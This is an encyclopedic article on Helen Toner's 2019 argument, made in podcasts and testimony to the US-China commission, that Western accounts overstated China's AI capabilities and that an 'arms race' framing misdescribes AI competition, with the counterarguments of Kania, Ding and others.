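# Helen Toner's argument that Western accounts overstate China's AI capabilities

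## How China came to be seen as an AI superpower, and what Toner saw in Beijing (2016 to 2018)

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects national security. She heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University in Washington that opened in January 2019. That year, soon after spending nine months in Beijing, she argued in interviews and testimony that Western accounts relied on weak evidence and overrated Chinese AI, and that "arms race" was a poor description of the competition between China and the United States. She testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, here "the Commission"), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic ties with China.

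Toner never claimed that China wasn't trying to lead in AI, or that it posed no danger. In the podcast interview *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked her whether the Chinese government was making a huge push to lead the world in machine learning. She said yes, and that she had no doubt it was acting more seriously than the American government. She treated its likelihood of success as a separate question.

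Most of the dispute concerns machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and especially deep learning, which does this with many-layered artificial neural networks. Toner treats AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, can affect every sector of the economy, with military use only a small part of its value. People who describe an AI arms race instead assume a contest for military superiority that one side wins, on the model of the Cold War nuclear build-up. Those who compare China and the United States look at papers, researchers, data and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. They also try to estimate the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. The later history also involves export controls, which are government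 limits on selling or sharing a technology abroad, here chiefly American limits on advanced chips for China. It also involves open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### From a board game to a national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. Many experts had expected such a result to take another decade. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match.

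Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that these losses had fed the country's ambitions, Quartz reported in July 2017. A press story posted that August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called AlphaGo a second "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 (CNAS, 2017). According to the story, the two professors had also helped shape China's plan, so they were in a position to know, though they spoke anonymously.

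The US government also contributed to this perception, apparently without meaning to. In 2016 the Obama administration's science council, the NSTC, published a survey of AI with a companion research plan. The plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, stated that the United States was "no longer leading the world in publication numbers" on deep learning. On August 30, 2016, the drafters had searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for "deep learning" and "deep neural net" and sorted the results by country. They repeated the search for publications with at least one citation and found that the United States had lost the lead there too. Searching for these terms could not distinguish landmark papers from routine ones, and requiring a single citation did little to narrow the results to influential work.

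The remark spread quickly. That October, a Washington Post reporter wrote that China had "effectively eclipsed" the United States in the number of deep-learning papers, which was a fair reading of the chart. But the South China Morning Post reprinted the article as *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, under a line about China edging ahead in the race to become the top world power in AI. *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, an Atlantic article of February 2017, gave better evidence of Chinese progress. It reported that researchers in China and the United States had placed nearly equal numbers of papers at a conference that Americans had historically dominated. Because reviewers select conference papers, parity there means more than parity in a keyword search, but the result still showed only near parity, and only at one conference.

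On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), the document that most Western accounts cite. The plan set goals in three steps, according to the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with globally advanced levels. By 2025, some technologies and applications were to be world-leading, and by 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The core industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030.

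The State Council acknowledged that China still trailed the developed countries overall. The council wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent fell far short of demand.

The translators warned against reading too much or too little into the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the commentary that accompanied their translation, described a document with several audiences. Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, called it a "Santa's list" of wishes and not a moonshot, which would have one clear objective. Some phrases were there to placate rival offices in the bureaucracy, and most of the aims were domestic, such as containing the health costs of an ageing population. But Creemers also thought it a mistake to dismiss the plan as paperwork,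 because it had money and political capital behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw in it a bid by the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, to stay relevant. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology who later worked with Toner at CSET, put more weight on the plan's ambition and thought China might surpass the United States.

Little of this appeared in the headlines. In 2017, Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S*. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2025, five years earlier than the actual target. In early 2018, a New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, compared the plan to the Apollo 11 mission, a comparison Creemers had rejected.

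In the same article, Kania told the Times that the American papers of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for the Chinese strategy, which should have reduced the alarm. Toner described the sequence as a little farcical when she and Kania appeared on *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a 2019 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Chinese officials saw that the United States had a strategy and wrote their own, she said; then the American administration changed, and Americans began to worry that China had a strategy and they didn't. Kania added that, as far as she could tell, the Chinese government had never translated the plan into English, which suggests that it wrote the boldest passages for domestic readers.

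Two other things helped the story along. One was an argument about data. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive who ran a Chinese venture capital firm for AI, told the Times that China had an enormous advantage because its large population would generate more data and its companies were readier to share it. Toner credits him with the slogan version: if data is the new oil, China is the Saudi Arabia of data. Lee had money in the outcome, but he was not alone, for the State Council had also named "massive data resources" among China's unique advantages. (Toner's reply, in brief, was that data for one application are often useless for another.)

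The other was that American defence planners were turning from terrorism and non-state groups to what they call near-peer adversaries, chiefly China and Russia. Toner told the Future of Life Institute that this shift was an important reason why Chinese AI became so conspicuous. Kania described a swing in opinion over the same period, from outright dismissal of the idea that China could innovate to fear that it was already winning. Toner said some people were claiming that China had clearly passed the United States in AI research, with arguments that "were not as well backed up as they could have been".

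### Nine months in Beijing

According to her USCC biography, Toner has a science degree and a diploma in languages from the University of Melbourne, and worked as a senior research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. In 2018 she lived in Beijing and studied how AI was developing in China, with an affiliation to the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. She then became the first director of strategy at CSET, which a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy had helped to set up. She later sat on the board of OpenAI. By November 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed her again, she was CSET's interim executive director. ChinaTalk covered the appointment in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*.

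Her evidence from Beijing was thin, and she was open about it. She had taught herself Chinese for two or three years before arriving, and she studied it for 20 hours a week once there. By the end she could manage most everyday conversations but still struggled with professional ones. She had two friends who were studying machine learning at Tsinghua University, among the most prestigious in the country. She also attended a couple of conferences, where she could roughly follow discussions between Chinese participants but found it hard to have in-depth conversations. She told the writer Julia Galef on the *Rationally Speaking* podcast episode *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (April 15, 2019) that she had had maybe five conversations of decent length with AI scientists. She told Wiblin and Harris that she felt "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China".

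Other Western analysts were gathering impressions that same year at meetings they were invited to. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) thanked the hosts of several, including a Beijing forum in July 2018 that Tsinghua co-organised and another in October that involved China's Academy of Military Science. Such invitations give analysts access to the foreign-policy and military establishment that a language student would not have, though a student who stays for nine months learns about daily life, such as which apps people have on their phones.

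Toner's first-hand knowledge of China was useful in Washington, where such knowledge was scarce. She told Wiblin that many of the Americans who worked on China every day had spent little time there, because travel to the country and contacts in it complicate a security clearance. When he asked whether even an amateur's understanding of China had helped her career, she said the cynical answer was yes, and agreed that this was essentially because everyone else knew even less. Her impressions could therefore carry more weight in Washington than five conversations would normally justify.

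### What she found there

Toner's clearest change of mind was about Baidu, which runs China's main search engine. Western writers often called it the Google of China, and before her stay she had expected a technically formidable company with many products that everybody used. In Beijing she found that hardly anyone used Baidu's maps, because another company's app was far more popular, and that Baidu had no counterpart to Gmail or Google Docs. She also heard many stories of mismanagement and internal fiefdoms. She told Galef on Rationally Speaking that her opinion of the company had fallen a long way, along with her expectations of what it would do next.

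One attentive resident can establish whether people use a maps app or whether a product exists, but the management stories are hearsay. Neither is evidence against the Council on Foreign Relations writer's 2017 claim that Baidu was "unambiguously one of the global leaders in AI research". That claim had some support, since NITRD had dated the moment when machines first outdid people at speech recognition to 2015, and the paper it cited, *Deep Speech 2*, came from Baidu's own researchers. A company can publish excellent speech research and still have a mediocre maps app. Toner's experience undermined the analogy with Google, and with it the habit of assuming that a firm had all of Google's strengths because it ran a search engine.

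Her second example was social credit, a set of government schemes for rating the conduct of people and companies. Western coverage often described it as a single score that the state had already given every citizen, which Toner thought was overblown. She told Wiblin and Harris that the government had "quite concerning plans", but that they were at the prototype stage. It also irritated her that people discussed social credit as though it were the whole of Chinese state control, when it seemed to be a fairly small part.

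She worried that this might lead listeners to conclude there was nothing to fear. She found the larger apparatus extremely concerning: the camps in Xinjiang, the western region where the government was imprisoning Muslims, along with mass surveillance and a censorship system that can make a message on the chat app WeChat vanish without the sender noticing. She did not dispute Western reporting on the camps. Living in Beijing probably taught her something about censorship at first hand, but it gave her no special view of Xinjiang, so her confidence there presumably rested on the same reporting that others had read. She therefore objected to only part of the Western coverage, the part that exaggerated a less serious story.

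When Toner asked technical people in the West how AI might affect society, they usually had an answer. They might dismiss her concerns and say that the thing to worry about was jobs. The Chinese professors she met did not seem interested in discussing the question. They told her that AI would be a good tool and would do what its users wanted, and that they had not thought about the risks. She offered Galef several possible explanations. People in China may learn early that it is dangerous to have strong opinions about how society should be. The professors she met may also have been unrepresentative, or wary of a strange foreigner with strange questions. Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk had not reached China yet. Toner was not convinced, because Western scientists had held views of some sort before that debate became widespread.

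Five conversations are too few to show which of these explanations is right, or even whether there is anything to explain. If a quarter of all Chinese AI scientists had well-developed views on the social effects of their work, five drawn at random would all lack such views about 24 percent of the time. If half had them, the figure would drop to 3 percent. The sample is therefore some evidence against the idea that such views were common, but only if the draw was random and the professors were candid, and Toner doubted both.

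People in China were publicly discussing the ethics and risks of AI years before official publications took up the dangers of advanced AI in 2026. Creemers and colleagues noted in August 2017 that the regulation and ethics of AI had become a major topic among the country's digital policy thinkers. Before Toner arrived in Beijing, the State Council had also listed lost jobs, violations of privacy and threats to social stability among the possible effects of AI, and had set 2020 as the date for a first set of ethical norms.

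## What she argued in 2019 about China's strength and strategy

Toner made her case about Chinese AI in pieces, on four occasions in 2019: Galef's podcast in April, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) on June 7, and interviews that Wiblin and the Future of Life Institute published in July and August. At the hearing she shared a panel with Kania and with Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student who led the work on China at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. She was usually answering a question about something people in Washington already believed, often in a minute or two, so she supported some claims with footnoted sources and others with anecdotes.

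### Counting papers

The belief that China had overtaken the United States in AI research rested largely on counts of papers. When Galef asked on Rationally Speaking whether the number of deep-learning papers meant anything, Toner said it did, but people kept quoting it without caveats. Some counts seemed to sort authors by whether they had a Chinese surname, which would credit China with the work of many American citizens. It was also unclear which country should get the credit when a Chinese citizen published from an American university, and raw totals ignored quality. Chinese academics might also have more reason to publish. Her partner, a chemistry doctoral student spending a month in Shanghai, had gathered that his professor's pay depended on how many papers the lab published.

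Her complaint about surnames is weak, because she named no study that had made the mistake and one prominent count had not. The AI Index 2018, a yearly report from Stanford, assigned each author to the country of his or her main organisation, so a paper with authors at Harvard and Oxford counted once for the United States and once for Europe. This method could even undercount China's papers. A global company's papers went to the country of its headquarters unless the author named a local office, so a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which Toner considered one of the best in China, might count as American. China still came out ahead of the United States, and Ding, citing the same report, told the Commission that it had led in AI papers since 2006.

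Her point about quality has much better support, also from the AI Index. In 2016, Chinese AI papers drew 15 percent fewer citations than the world average and American ones drew 83 percent more, so the average American paper drew a little over twice as many as the average Chinese one. The story about the professor's pay is second-hand and concerns chemistry, but Ding cited an econometric study of a similar incentive, which found that Chinese subsidies had inflated the number of patents by more than 20 percent.

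### Purchases and satellite images

Toner disputed the argument that China has a built-in advantage in AI because machine learning needs data and China, with its larger population and weaker privacy controls, has more of it. She told Galef that no step in this argument was completely false, but that the word "data" covers too much. A developer needs data relevant to the problem at hand, and the data that China has in such quantity are mostly about consumers.

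Toner gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a program trained on millions of purchases from Taobao, the Chinese counterpart to Amazon. The program would be very good at predicting what people buy on Taobao. But more purchase records would not help an army find vehicles in overhead images, which is close to what the Pentagon was attempting with Project Maven, its programme for tagging such imagery, because the records contain no labelled images of vehicles. The army would need overhead images, and Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the United States had a massive lead in that kind of data. She explained in her written testimony that American forces had far more bases and platforms than China's, in more environments, gathering data from many more sensors.

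Toner also replied that American companies often had as many users as their Chinese rivals, because they had users all over the world. Press reports, meanwhile, described data at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, as stuck in separate parts of the firm. She also argued that some programs need no collected data. The original AlphaGo learned first from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. This last argument works best for games. A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the rules are fixed, but Toner told Wiblin that battlefields are highly unpredictable, with an adversary trying to deceive the machine.

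Toner made a concession about transfer learning, in which a developer trains a model on one large dataset and then adapts it to a different problem, often with a much smaller dataset. She told Wiblin that the technique was getting better and better, and that the chat logs of huge numbers of consumers might have some use in language understanding. This was a larger concession than her tone suggested, because the better transfer learning works, the more data resembles the all-purpose resource she said it was not. Her case is easier to make with purchases and satellite images, which have almost nothing in common, than with language. GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator she mentioned later in the same interview, had learned from a broad collection of web pages and could attempt several tasks it had not been separately trained for. Those pages were mostly in English, though, and Toner had already told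 Galef that the whole internet is in English. That was an exaggeration, but it suggests that the United States had the advantage in general text.

Kania, who took Chinese ambitions more seriously than the other two witnesses, mostly agreed about data. She told the Commission that the value of data depended on the application, and named medicine and genetics as fields where China's data might matter.

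### Who moves where

Toner thought that the United States' advantage in talent was "ours to lose", because so many of the world's researchers wanted to work there. In her view, many people overlooked this when they assumed that China's population would let it overtake the United States in AI research, as it was doing in the size of its economy. Using National Science Foundation figures for 2015, she wrote that 59 percent of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States came from abroad, as did 51 percent of those with master's degrees. More than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian students in American doctoral programmes in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay. Records of where graduates lived five and ten years later suggested that nearly as many did.

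These figures cover computer scientists in general, and the 59 percent includes people from every country, so it doesn't measure how much American AI depended on China. One commissioner, Kenneth Lewis, asked Toner how many Chinese students in the United States were working on AI. She didn't have a number. She thought the share among Silicon Valley workers was around 20 percent, and he answered that this told him nothing. A ten-year stay rate is also dated, because it covers people who graduated at least ten years earlier, when Chinese laboratories had less to offer them.

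Her testimony ended with a chart comparing how many patent holders each country gains and loses through migration, taken from *Global Talent Flows*, a 2016 paper by the economists Kerr, Kerr, Özden and Parsons. Describing the chart to Wiblin and Harris, "just eyeballing" it, she said China was losing around 50,000 people "a year" and the United States had a net gain of around 190,000. A net gain of 190,000 inventors in a single year is very hard to believe, because the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, had a cap for companies of 85,000 new visas a year across all occupations. The chart almost certainly adds up several years. If it covers ten, China's net loss was about 5,000 a year. The slip made the yearly drain from China sound much bigger than it probably was, but it doesn't affect her written testimony, which quotes no numbers from the chart, or the contrast between the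 two countries, which is the same whether the figures cover one year or several.

The argument also has a gap, because China's population is large enough that it could gain a great deal just by keeping its own graduates. Toner expected it to get gradually better at that. She told Wiblin that she could not see China becoming a hub for foreign talent without massive political change, and that the idea of 50,000 talented people leaving America for a better life in China was ludicrous. Kania told the Commission that China might have a major advantage in talent in 10 or 20 years. Toner's claim was about the present, and it depended on American immigration policy, which she thought was getting worse.

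### Ingenuity and routine work

Toner told the Commission that strength in fundamental research was "the backbone of American advantage in AI", and she regretted that Washington had made no major effort to strengthen it during the deep-learning boom, while China and others had. Kai-Fu Lee, by contrast, had argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China was well placed because the big discoveries in deep learning had already happened. He thought the remaining work was the long, routine job of applying them, at which Chinese companies excelled.

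Which people to count depends on whether ingenuity or routine work decides the contest. Ding separated AI practitioners, who can apply existing software to a problem, from AI experts, who do fundamental research or can lead a project from start to finish. A Tsinghua study that used a broad definition estimated China's talent pool at about 65 percent of the American one. Element AI, a Canadian company, used a narrow definition and found 2 percent of the world's experts in China and 41 percent in the United States. China was therefore far behind in 2019 if ingenuity is decisive, but within reach of the United States if routine work is.

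Toner mostly asserted the importance of basic research rather than arguing for it, and her favourite analogy partly undercuts the claim. She told Wiblin that asking who will get AI first is as odd as asking who will get electricity first. She thought the better question was who can put AI into widespread use, which is close to Lee's question. Ding acknowledged the same difficulty when a commissioner invited him to argue against himself. He said that analysts might be paying too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, and that China might spread some new technologies faster even if Americans kept inventing them. He still expected the United States to do better over time, partly because it would take more care to prevent accidents that destroy trust in a technology.

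### The tools in Xinjiang

Western accounts often treated the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang as a showcase for advanced Chinese AI. Toner thought the Communist Party would be delighted with that description. In her testimony, she called the facial recognition and predictive policing used there "straightforward applications of widely available data analysis tools", and pointed out that the authorities also relied on checkpoints, phone searches, eavesdropping and informers. She thought the deciding factor was the Party's willingness to pursue totalitarian ends, so withholding American research would not stop the repression.

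When Lewis questioned her, Toner went further and said that people had "a little overstated" the role of AI in the abuses. This doesn't follow from the ordinariness of the tools, since a camera system that any government could buy may still be indispensable to the police who use it. Kania disagreed at the hearing. She thought surveillance technology was at the heart of the repression, and that the fear it caused was real even where the systems were incomplete. An activist from Human Rights Watch had told her that people in Xinjiang were afraid to speak. Neither Toner nor Kania offered a way to measure how much of the repression depended on AI, so they did not resolve the disagreement.

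Toner told Wiblin that the use of AI in Xinjiang had changed how she saw *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report she co-wrote. Its framing had left out state surveillance, which she thought would be much harder to leave out now. She was less sure that Chinese authoritarianism threatened US security, because she had not yet heard a full version of that argument that she found compelling.

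### Overrated and incoherent?

In her written testimony, Toner set out to correct misconceptions about AI as a technology. She discussed data, talent, research and standards at length and described China as working hard to catch up, but she did not argue in general that people overrate China. Her position is nonetheless commonly summarised as saying that China is overrated in AI and its strategy is incoherent. The page for her Rationally Speaking episode does list why "measures of China's AI capabilities are overstated" among its topics, but the programme wrote that list, and the phrase refers to measures, such as counts of papers.

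Toner came closest to such a thesis in the question session. A commissioner asked whether Ding and Kania were contradicting each other, and Toner offered to reconcile them. She said that Kania had studied China's intentions and Ding its capabilities. She added that China was clearly paying attention to AI, but that the indicators suggested it had "not yet had significant success". Kania replied that there was already substantial evidence of results in defence technology, and mentioned hypersonic weapons and the use of machine learning on satellite data.

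By August, Toner's wording was milder. She told the Future of Life Institute that China was investing very heavily and seeing some results, but that it was "not at all clear" that it had caught up with the United States in any meaningful way. That view is compatible with China being the second-strongest country in the field. In July she had also reminded Wiblin that Americans had a history of underestimating how fast China could develop new capabilities, which is unexpected if her message is that China is overrated.

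Toner did not call China's strategy incoherent in her testimony, in her answers to the commissioners or in the August interview. Some readers may have got that idea from her account of how the 2017 plan began. She said that the American example had prompted the plan, but she did not say that China had copied it. A government that borrows the idea of having a strategy can still write a coherent one.

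Her closing advice in August probably did more to create the impression. She recommended worrying less that Beijing's plans would run like "a well-oiled machine" and succeed at the first attempt, and more about the Party's readiness to use extremely oppressive measures and about America's ability to attract talent. She was warning against assuming perfect execution, which few strategies anywhere achieve. She described the American government, not the Chinese one, as struggling to act with a single purpose. She told Galef it was "kind of a miracle" when so large a bureaucracy managed to plan ahead at all.

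### Ding's case

Ding was the witness who argued directly that Western accounts had inflated China's position. He and Toner had written together in *Foreign Affairs* the year before, which may help explain why people confuse their views. He told the Commission that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI, and that much of the research behind the hype used "AI" so loosely that it could mean anything from mathematics to drone swarms. His example was a 2018 white paper in which a House subcommittee warned that China's growing investment in AI threatened American leadership, but cited as evidence only China's spending on research of all kinds.

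To address this, he compared the countries separately on research inputs and outputs, on the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and on individual fields such as computer vision.

| Ding's measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in another jurisdiction | 4% | 32% |
| Companies among the 20 biggest research spenders in software and computer services, 2018 | 3 | 12 |
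| Share of AI open-source software with its main developers in the country | 13% | 66% |
| Share of world funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Facial recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | fewer than 150 |
| Military patents with "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract, 2003–2015 | fewer than 100 | over 700 |

China was ahead in start-up funding and facial recognition, the latter partly because of its more expansive surveillance, according to Ding. The United States was ahead in the technology that other developers build on. Toner had made a similar point about TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free software from Google and Facebook that most of the world, including China, was using to build deep-learning systems.

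The military figures are the least convincing. They stop two years before the 2017 plan, and "unmanned" includes many drones with little or no AI. Kania pointed out that much Chinese military research is secret and may never show up in patents, and Ding deferred to her. Another commissioner, Roy Kamphausen, wondered whether Ding was doing some special pleading for the West and asked what Chinese scholars made of his argument. Ding answered that many of his sources were Chinese and that they tended to play down China's advantages. The open-source figures, for instance, came from a Chinese government white paper. That is a fair defence, but the paper's contributors included Baidu and Huawei, which called open-source software a field that China had to fight for. Companies that want support for a field have a reason to describe it as weak.

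Ding also supplied the best evidence for calling China's strategy badly coordinated. Within a year of the 2017 plan, 15 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued their own AI plans, and the combined local targets for the industry in 2020 were nearly three times the national target. In robotics, earlier local programmes had duplicated each other's projects and produced a glut of low-value goods. He did not conclude that the effort would fail, and he thought the long-term drive to train and recruit researchers was producing some results. He also told Kamphausen that American chip designers had built up an advantage over many years, but that a move to chips customised for AI could give newcomers, including China, an opening.

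## The case against an arms race and its use in policy debates (2019 to 2023)

Toner's objection to the phrase "arms race" concerned what kind of technology AI is, and did not depend on patents, papers or any other measure of who was ahead. She explained the objection most fully to Wiblin and Harris, a few weeks after the hearing.

### Warheads and electricity

Toner contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which she described as about as discrete as a technology can be. An analyst can ask whether a country can build one and, if so, how many it has and of which types. There are no equivalent questions for AI, because the term covers many techniques that gradually improve software of every kind. Even autonomous weapons are hard to count, since a land mine already acts without a human decision, and so, arguably, does an automated missile defence system. Toner suggested replacing "AI" in a sentence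 with "advanced statistics" to see whether the sentence still makes sense, a test she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington.

She preferred to compare AI with electricity, which affected armies mainly through communications, transport and supply chains, and far less through electrical weapons. Wiblin wondered whether the countries that electrified first had still gained an advantage, perhaps by growing rich enough to pursue their colonial ambitions. Toner did not dispute this, but repeated that what matters is who puts a technology to widespread use. She had already admitted that she needed to read more about the history of electrification. Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe later studied that history in *Engines of Power*, a 2023 paper that Ding (2023) cited in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. They argued that electricity changed warfare broadly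 but slowly, and that such technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. That supports Toner's view that there is no finishing line, but it also means that a lead in the technology can eventually become a military advantage.

In an arms race, each side's gain is the other's loss. Toner thought most AI research worked differently, because laboratories published their results and anyone could build on them. In her written testimony to the Commission, she cited 40 research grants that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had announced in December 2018, 23 of them to Chinese institutions. She took the first five Chinese grants in alphabetical order by author, which covered rehabilitation, question-answering, picking out objects in video, machine translation and system architecture. Alphabetical order is a fair way to avoid choosing convenient cases, but software that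 picks out objects in video is also useful for surveillance. Toner acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that the same basic research on computer vision can serve both oppressive and harmless uses.

She attributed the popularity of the arms-race idea to existing worries in Washington about the rise of China, and said AI was "easy to map onto that space". She also thought the machine learning of 2019 was far too brittle for a battlefield. Unlike the comparison with warheads, this argument depended on the state of the technology at the time.

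Even Kania, the military specialist, called the arms-race framing "wrong and misleading". But she also told the hearing that AI improves existing weapons in ways that outsiders cannot easily measure, so each military tends to assume the worst about the other, and this uncertainty could itself drive an arms race. Toner partly agreed. She told Wiblin that a military's job is to be paranoid, and that it was natural to worry about what China might be developing in secret. Two governments may therefore race to develop a technology that neither can measure, and they will find it harder to stop because inspectors can't verify limits on it.

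### Two separate claims

The episode page for Rationally Speaking lists the flaws in the arms-race idea and the overstated measures of China's capabilities as separate topics, but journalists tended to merge them. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, countered the belief in an arms race with Ding's view that China's abilities were exaggerated. The two questions are independent, because a country can be behind in an arms race, as the Soviet Union was in long-range missiles around 1960, and two countries can be equally advanced in a technology that they use mostly to run hospitals and warehouses.

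American officials have since claimed both that China is behind in AI and that the United States is in an AI arms race. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played clips of two members of President Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". The two statements are consistent with each other, but Toner's position matches only the first. Her 2019 assessment of China's progress agrees with Bessent's, while her argument about the technology is an objection to Burgum's.

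### What she asked for

Toner told Wiblin that she most wanted the commissioners to stop thinking of AI as a widget they could lock inside the country's borders. In her written testimony, she argued that broad restrictions would backfire. Limits on publishing and collaboration would slow American laboratories, which build on one another's results. They would also prompt researchers to leave for countries such as Canada and Britain, which were recruiting them, or to go home to China or Russia. Export controls would directly affect foreign researchers in American laboratories, because American law can treat their work on a controlled technology as an export.

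Toner had no figures for how many researchers would leave. The closest evidence she offered Wiblin was researchers' outrage when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. This does little to show that they would emigrate, which is much harder than complaining about a company. She had better grounds for thinking that controls on research would fail, since nearly all the research was already online.

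She did accept narrow controls. She urged the Commission to adopt a test from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, under which a technology deserves more control if it meets three conditions:

- It is essential to military technology, and not just usable by the military.
- Few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it.
- The United States is truly ahead, and only countries with similar export controls develop the technology.

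Toner judged that the vast majority of AI research met none of them. Advanced chips come much closer to meeting them, especially the second and third, so her 2019 testimony is weak support for arguments against chip controls.

Her other proposals were meant to strengthen the United States. She suggested lifting the caps on visas or green cards for AI workers and giving foreign students a clear path to permanent residence. She told Wiblin that immigration bills tended to grow into a comprehensive reform that no one wanted to deal with, so CSET was also looking for changes the executive branch could make alone. She asked for more money for basic research through the National Science Foundation, and for standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When Commissioner Lewis asked what AI standards were, Toner admitted that it was "a little unclear", but gave the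 example that engineers needed a way to measure whether a machine-learning system was reliable enough for work where a failure would be dangerous.

Toner's arguments were still about how the United States should compete with China. She wanted it to be the world's leading hub for AI talent, and wrote that keeping out top Chinese researchers would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government".

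### The commissioners' challenges

James Talent, a former senator, raised the obvious objection that although openness was a great American strength, Beijing planned to let Americans develop the technology and then take it. Toner shared his concern but thought the usual picture of theft was misleading. She said a visiting researcher could take home a formula for rocket fuel and use it at once, whereas Google and Facebook gained strength from having the whole world build on their software. Her answer works well for software platforms but poorly for a private dataset, which a thief can copy. Another commissioner, Michael Wessel, compared American data and algorithms to an almost open lock box, and Toner agreed that the United States could hardly invest enough in defensive cybersecurity.

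Thea Lee, who co-chaired the hearing, asked whether there would be a recognisable turning point, or whether Americans would notice only when it was too late. Toner doubted there would be a turning point and expected a long series of software improvements. She thought the Pentagon's most important AI problem was how it bought software and managed its data.

The witnesses differed most on military AI. Kania described Chinese work on drone swarms, autonomous submarines and software to support commanders' decisions, and thought the Chinese military might surpass the American one in years or perhaps decades. She admitted that many of these projects were at an early stage and that she could speak mainly about activity, not results. When two commissioners pressed her for proof that China meant to surpass the United States rather than equal it, she cited remarks by President Xi Jinping and a Chinese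 military textbook. Ding preferred indicators that allowed comparison, and these showed the United States ahead. He agreed that AI might revolutionise warfare, but argued that Americans needed to know where they stood before choosing between hasty and deliberate action.

Toner's statement that China had not yet had significant success was consistent with Ding's indicators. Those indicators are least reliable for secret military work, so Kania had the better case for caution here. Although she could not show that China had succeeded, patent data could not rule it out.

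The last commissioner to speak, Jeffrey Fiedler, said the US government had a poor record of estimating Chinese capabilities and had misjudged how fast China could modernise its military. He then asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in companies that helped oppress people in Xinjiang. At first she said she did not know enough to give a clear yes or no. Fiedler complained that everyone would support sanctions on cattle prods, but that people found "all kinds of intellectual arguments" once the harm was less direct. Toner then said a ban should probably be at the top of the list of responses.

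Press coverage made Toner sound more certain about AI's role in Xinjiang than she had been. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) quoted her as testifying that "the reason Xinjiang is happening is not AI". In the Commission's transcript, she said that people had overstated the role of AI a little.

### The case for alarm

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, contributed to two of the best-known assessments that took the opposing view. In 2020 he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which described China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military AI. Their evidence included China's growing strength in research and its success with applications such as facial recognition. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics and policy, objected that assessments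 centred on innovation, like theirs, exaggerate the challenge to American leadership.

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Congress created in 2018. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission called for more research funding and a workforce trained in AI, according to Fortune (2019). In its final report of March 2021, it warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Toner's description of the situation in 2019 doesn't contradict this conditional forecast.

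Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, went much further. After resigning in 2021, he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. He blamed weak cyber defences in government, long debates about the ethics of AI, and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. Chaillan knew the Pentagon from the inside, but his complaints are better evidence of American failings than of Chinese strength. Toner had already answered the complaint about Google in 2019, pointing out that Amazon and Microsoft were competing for an enormous Pentagon cloud contract and that Google was still working on other military research.

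There is a case for alarm even if China is not yet ahead. Washington may spend too much on laboratories and scholarships if it overrates China, but it may discover in a war that it has underrated China. The history Fiedler cited supports this argument, and Toner had conceded to Wiblin that Americans had underestimated China's pace before.

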